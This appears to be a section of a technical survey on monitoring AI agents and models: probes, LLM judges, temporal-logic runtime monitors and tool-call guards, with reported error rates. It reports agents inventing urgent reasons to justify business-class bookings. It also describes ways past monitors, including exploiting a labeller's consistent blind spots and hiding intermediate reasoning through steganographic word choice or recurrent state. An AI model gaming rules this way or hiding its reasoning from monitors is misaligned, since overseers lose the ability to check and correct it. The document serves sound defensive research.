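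A probe that takes the maximum score across positions detects that something occurred somewhere in an input of any length, but every extra position adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, the probe would raise a false alarm on 0.9% of inputs with 9,000 tokens and on 59% of inputs with 900,000.

Neither calculation depends on the order of the positions. If each activation encoded only its own event, the logs "approve, delete" and "delete, approve" would get the same score, and neither probe could check the approval rule (no deletion without an earlier approval). But activations from the middle of a transformer also contain information about earlier tokens. If the activation at each deletion encodes whether an approval came before it, taking the maximum is enough. The maximum is enough for any safety property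 if each activation encodes whether its event completes a violation, because a log violates such a property exactly when some event in it does so. The maximum then computes only the outermost "once" of a temporal formula, and the monitored model has to compute the rest. Nobody trained that model to track the monitor's rule, so its activations may not contain the necessary information.

### Probes and judges on very long inputs

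Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. To make long test inputs, they surrounded requests with code from software repositories. The harmless inputs made this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also prompted three Gemini 2.5 models to judge the same inputs. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Monitor | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
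|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, trained on long inputs too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Sum of several maxima | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest weighted mean in any ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 |

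The mean probe missed nearly every attack in the long inputs. The probe with several maxima caught nearly all of them but raised many false alarms, and a version with 20 maxima raised them on 82% of harmless inputs. Averaging within short windows and then taking the maximum kept both misses and false alarms low, because a single stray high score counts for less and text outside a window doesn't affect its average.

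The mean probe failed to detect whether a harmful request had occurred somewhere because it computes the wrong function for that task. Computational power doesn't explain these results. A two-state machine can do the task if it can recognise a harmful request, while a threshold on an average can do a harder one, deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, which no finite-state machine can do.

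Many of the remaining errors are unrelated to length. When an attack developed over several turns of conversation, the windowed probe missed 26% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues also had a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. When that model was Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

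### Judges that read the whole log

The limits on fixed depth apply to a classifier that reads the log with its own network and answers after one pass. They matter most for the swap rule, which forbids publishing slot one while it holds the secret. A language model acting as a judge can avoid these limits by writing out its working before it answers. But this result shows only that some weights could do so, and judges often fail on much easier rules.

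*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested LLM judges on artificial logs whose events were sentences about things such as a red oval alongside a deer. The events were trivial to recognise, so any errors came from combining them. One rule required event A to be followed at some point by event B. A machine with three states can check this rule. The smaller models' accuracy began to fall once A and B were about ten steps apart and was near chance at longer distances, in a test of up to 1,000 steps. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy fell with distance on a rule that accepted any of 16 different sequences of events. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules to check at once rose from one to twenty.

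*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) compared nine language-model judges with a 20-line program. Each had to decide whether an assistant's answer to a request for one customer's data contained another customer's record. In the easiest version, a leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The program checked whether the value was on the list of possible values for that field and was always right. The judges averaged 60.9% (guessing scores 50%). In a comparison of prompts, telling the judges what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of them could do much of the check but didn't do it unprompted. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may do better.

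No judge can succeed if the leaked value looks just like the customer's own. Xu measures how different the logs with and without a leak are by their total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With equal weight on both kinds of log, a monitor that reads a single log has an accuracy of at most

> ½ + ½ TV.

Running the request a second time can supply the missing information. When Xu reran it with the other customer's data changed and gave the judges a rule for comparing the two answers, their accuracy rose to 90.0%. Asking the judges only to imagine the second run left their accuracy at 50.4%.

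### A network for the symbols, a program for the rule

Alamdari and colleagues propose using a language model only to recognize events. The rule to be monitored is written as a formula of temporal logic, and the model lists which of the formula's symbols apply to each step of the log. After each step, a program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the log must still satisfy. If the rule is "pick something up and later put it down", only "put it down" remains after the first pickup. The program raises an alarm if the formula becomes false. They proved that every alarm is correct if the labels are correct.

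They compared this method with judges on the logs of agents in three simulated environments. The hybrid, with a small model as its labeller, outperformed even the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had much of their trouble in combining events. The comparison may favour the hybrid somewhat, because the researchers determined the right answers by running the hybrid's own program on perfect labels. That program starts again after each violation, and a judge may not read the English rule that way.

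*LEANGUARD* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a similar program. Its rules are formulas built from "previously", "once" and "since", with optional time windows, and its central theorem is that the program returns true exactly when the formula is true of the log.

Premise 5 does not apply to the hybrid, because the network only supplies labels and a program checks the rule. A program with a stack can check the scope rule, which requires nested permissions to close in reverse order, whatever class of languages the labeller can recognise. The program checks the symbols it receives exactly, so any remaining error comes from the labels or from a formula that doesn't match what the developer meant.

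### Checking agents' tool calls

The labels are easiest to get right when an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests with a name and arguments that ordinary software can read. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each proposed call before it runs. One of its rules, which resembles the approval rule, bars an agent from looking up a customer's order before confirming that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the log into logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether the log could still end up satisfying the rules after the call. If not, the model has to generate another call.

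They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. The table shows how often agents with open-weight models followed the rules, on average.

| Guard | Rules followed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 73.8 |
| AgentSpec, hand-written rules with weaker guarantees | 82.3 |
| Agent-C | 100 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the figure from 77.4% without a guard to 100%, and raised the share of tasks that the agent completed while following the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. The theorem behind the system guarantees a score of 100%, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The score covers only the rules as the researchers encoded them, which may not capture everything the company's written policy means.

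Some rules depend on text that ordinary programs can't easily read. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the task description and free-text tool outputs into symbols. Another model translates the company's manual into temporal formulas in advance, and a program checks every call against them. The program also stops the agent from finishing while a duty is outstanding. The monitor can enforce "do not finish before booking the trip" because that rule has bad prefixes, whereas "eventually book the trip" has none.

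Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if all five attempts at it succeeded. On one set of office tasks, an agent based on Gemma 4 succeeded on 51% of tasks without a guard, 28% with DynaGuard and 72% with MENTOR. They attribute the weak results of other guards largely to agents that kept repeating a blocked call because nothing told them what to do instead. On a banking benchmark, the same agent's success rate rose from 33% to 80%. An agent can fail these tasks by leaving a duty undone, even if it does nothing forbidden, so the figures don't measure how often the monitor is wrong.

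Several other systems divide the work in the same way. *Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences of calls with regular expressions that can store and compare data, and uses a language-model classifier to check conditions written in natural language. *VIGIL* (2026) builds on Schneider's theory of enforceable policies. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), Amazon has also recently added support for temporal policies.

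The rules that developers write for such systems seem simple. *Agentproof* (2026) defines 15 safety policies from six areas, such as privacy and software operations, and all 15 compile to finite-state machines. This fits Schneider's expectation that real policies need only modest storage, but 15 policies chosen by one research group are a small sample.

### How labelling errors spread

A labeller that is wrong about one event in 1,000 sounds reliable. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in a log of 500 events is

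> 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Current labellers may be less accurate than that. In Alamdari and colleagues' three environments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 78%, 99% and 99% accurate. Larger models did no better than small ones in the hardest environment, where all six models were between 77% and 79% accurate.

Whether an error matters depends on the rule.

| Rule | How long a wrong label can affect the verdict |
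|---|---|
| Approval | Until the next approval that the labeller reads correctly |
| Mode | Until the next mode switch that it reads correctly |
| Toggle, swap | Until another error happens to cancel it |
| Release | Until an opposite error, but it matters only when the count is near zero |
| Scope | Usually until a false alarm, when the wrong permission is on top of the stack |
| Copy | For the rest of the comparison, usually as a false alarm |

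In the approval and mode rules, some events put the machine into the same state whatever state it was in before. After a real approval, for example, the monitor's earlier state no longer matters. In the toggle and swap rules, every event only rearranges the states, so different states stay different. If a monitor has the wrong slot for the secret, it will still have the wrong slot after every later swap.

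For the toggle rule, which forbids action after an odd number of toggles, two errors cancel each other out. If every event is a possible toggle, the monitor is in the wrong state after *n* events with probability

> (1 − 0.998ⁿ) / 2,

which is 32% for 500 events. A developer can limit the damage by having the software record the lock's actual position from time to time. With a correct reading every 50 events, the probability never exceeds 5%.

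Hahn and Rofin used average sensitivity to explain why transformers struggle to learn parity. It also limits the effect of labelling errors, because on random strings the probability that independent errors change the verdict is at most the error rate times the average sensitivity. For 500 events and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 50% for parity, about 2% for majority and 0.1% for a rule that depends only on the first event. Rules that are hard to learn because of their high average sensitivity are therefore also vulnerable to labelling errors, even when a program combines the labels.

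Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A labeller that doesn't recognise a certain script as a deletion will probably miss it every time, and an agent that discovers this can keep using the script. Running the same labeller several times and taking the most common answer doesn't fix these errors.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a network report "unknown", along with its confidence, when it can't supply a reliable symbol. The program can then track every state the machine might be in and raise an alarm if the next event would be a violation in any of them. The next switch removes the uncertainty under the mode rule, but under the toggle rule one unreadable event leaves both states possible for the rest of the log, so the monitor has to block every later action.

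A less drastic option is to track probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies systems such as a plane that has to judge from noisy cameras whether a runway is clear. The monitor estimates the risk of a violation from everything observed so far and raises an alarm above a chosen threshold. It is not exact, but it can be cautious, because when the probabilities are uncertain it uses the highest risk compatible with them.

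### Replacing a rule with a stricter one

If a rule needs unlimited memory, a developer can enforce a stricter rule that needs only limited memory. For example, the scope rule could also forbid having more than 20 permissions open at once. Every log that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one, so an exact monitor for the new rule misses no violations of the old one. However, it raises false alarms on logs that satisfy the old rule but exceed the 20-permission limit.

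The cap gives an ordinary program little advantage, since it could keep a longer stack just as easily. It matters more if the rule must be written in a notation that covers only finite-state rules, or if a network must check it, because the capped rule is star-free and a network with hard attention can therefore check it.

A developer can easily measure how many harmless logs a cap of 20 open permissions would reject by counting those that ever exceed it. A monitor can also refuse the 21st permission without stopping the task, so that the agent can close another permission first. In theory there is no best cap, because a higher one always permits more lawful logs and still gives a finite-state rule.

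Other rules have similar substitutes. The release rule becomes regular if an agent may hold at most 1,000 units of a resource at once. *SoK* (2026) points out that ordinary temporal logic can't express a limit on a monitor's rate of false alarms over a recent window, because the logic can't calculate with numbers, but that a finite encoding can. For example, a program could store the last 100 verdicts.

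A substitute can also be looser than the original and miss violations. A monitor that counts open permissions without recording their types never raises a false alarm under the scope rule, but it can't detect when the agent closes permissions in the wrong order. For the copy rule, a program can store a 256-bit cryptographic hash of the approved command and compare it with the hash of the executed one. It misses only altered commands with the same hash, which are extremely hard to find if the hash function is good.

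A monitor that enforces a rule perfectly may still raise too many false alarms if the rule is too strict. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor for temporal rules. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the monitor's generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of the harmless runs. Few developers would keep using a monitor with that many false alarms, even if it applied its rules correctly.

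### Concepts without an agreed definition

All this assumes that the rule's symbols have clear meanings. "No transaction above $10,000 without authorisation" is easy to translate into symbols, but "always greet the customer warmly", an example from Alamdari and colleagues, is not. They warn that formal rules may not capture the full complexity of social concepts, and that choosing what to encode also means choosing whose interests come first.

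Translating a vague concept into a symbol may change the rule. Anand and colleagues found that agents often booked business-class flights after inventing an urgent reason. Their system sets the symbol "urgent" according to the task description, so the program checks whether the request mentions urgency, which is probably a sensible substitute for checking whether the trip is really urgent.

"Harmful" is even harder to define. In Kramár and colleagues' data, a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach is labelled harmless, while a request for instructions for a certain kind of database attack is labelled harmful. Security experts chose the labels, and the researchers suspect that some of the monitors' apparent errors are labelling errors. If two equally qualified experts disagree about 5% of logs, any monitor contradicts one of them on each of those logs. Its error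 rate, averaged over the two experts' labels, is therefore at least 2.5%, however powerful the network is.

Nobody has defined the set of logs that break a rule against harmful behaviour, so it doesn't yet make sense to ask whether a monitor enforces such a rule exactly, or which level of the Chomsky hierarchy the rule belongs to. A developer can still choose a standard and measure errors against it, which involves judgements of value as well as fact. For example, when Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks.

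### The monitored model's own depth

Depth limits also apply to the model being monitored. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitors should read a model's reasoning. If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, a transformer has to write intermediate results in its text, where a monitor can read them. Korbak and colleagues add that current models may tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

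The argument covers only tasks that need long serial reasoning. Planning a complicated attack may require it, but deleting a file or sending a password to a stranger does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a single pass may allow thousands of operations in sequence. Models currently seem to use little of this capacity, since Qwen3-32B could not multiply even four permutations without writing out its steps. That makes them easier to monitor than the theory guarantees, but better training could remove this advantage even if the networks got no deeper.

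The intermediate results in a model's text may not be readable. A model that tracks a secret's slot through a series of swaps could write the slot's number after each swap, or it could encode the same number in its choice among five synonyms in an ordinary-looking sentence. A monitor that doesn't know the code couldn't recover the number from the synonym. Korbak and colleagues call chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity partly because training might make the text less informative.

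The argument also depends on the architecture. Looped transformers and recurrent layers pass on intermediate results that never appear in the text. A recurrent layer with the extended version of DeltaNet's update, for example, can track the secret through any number of swaps while the model writes about something else.
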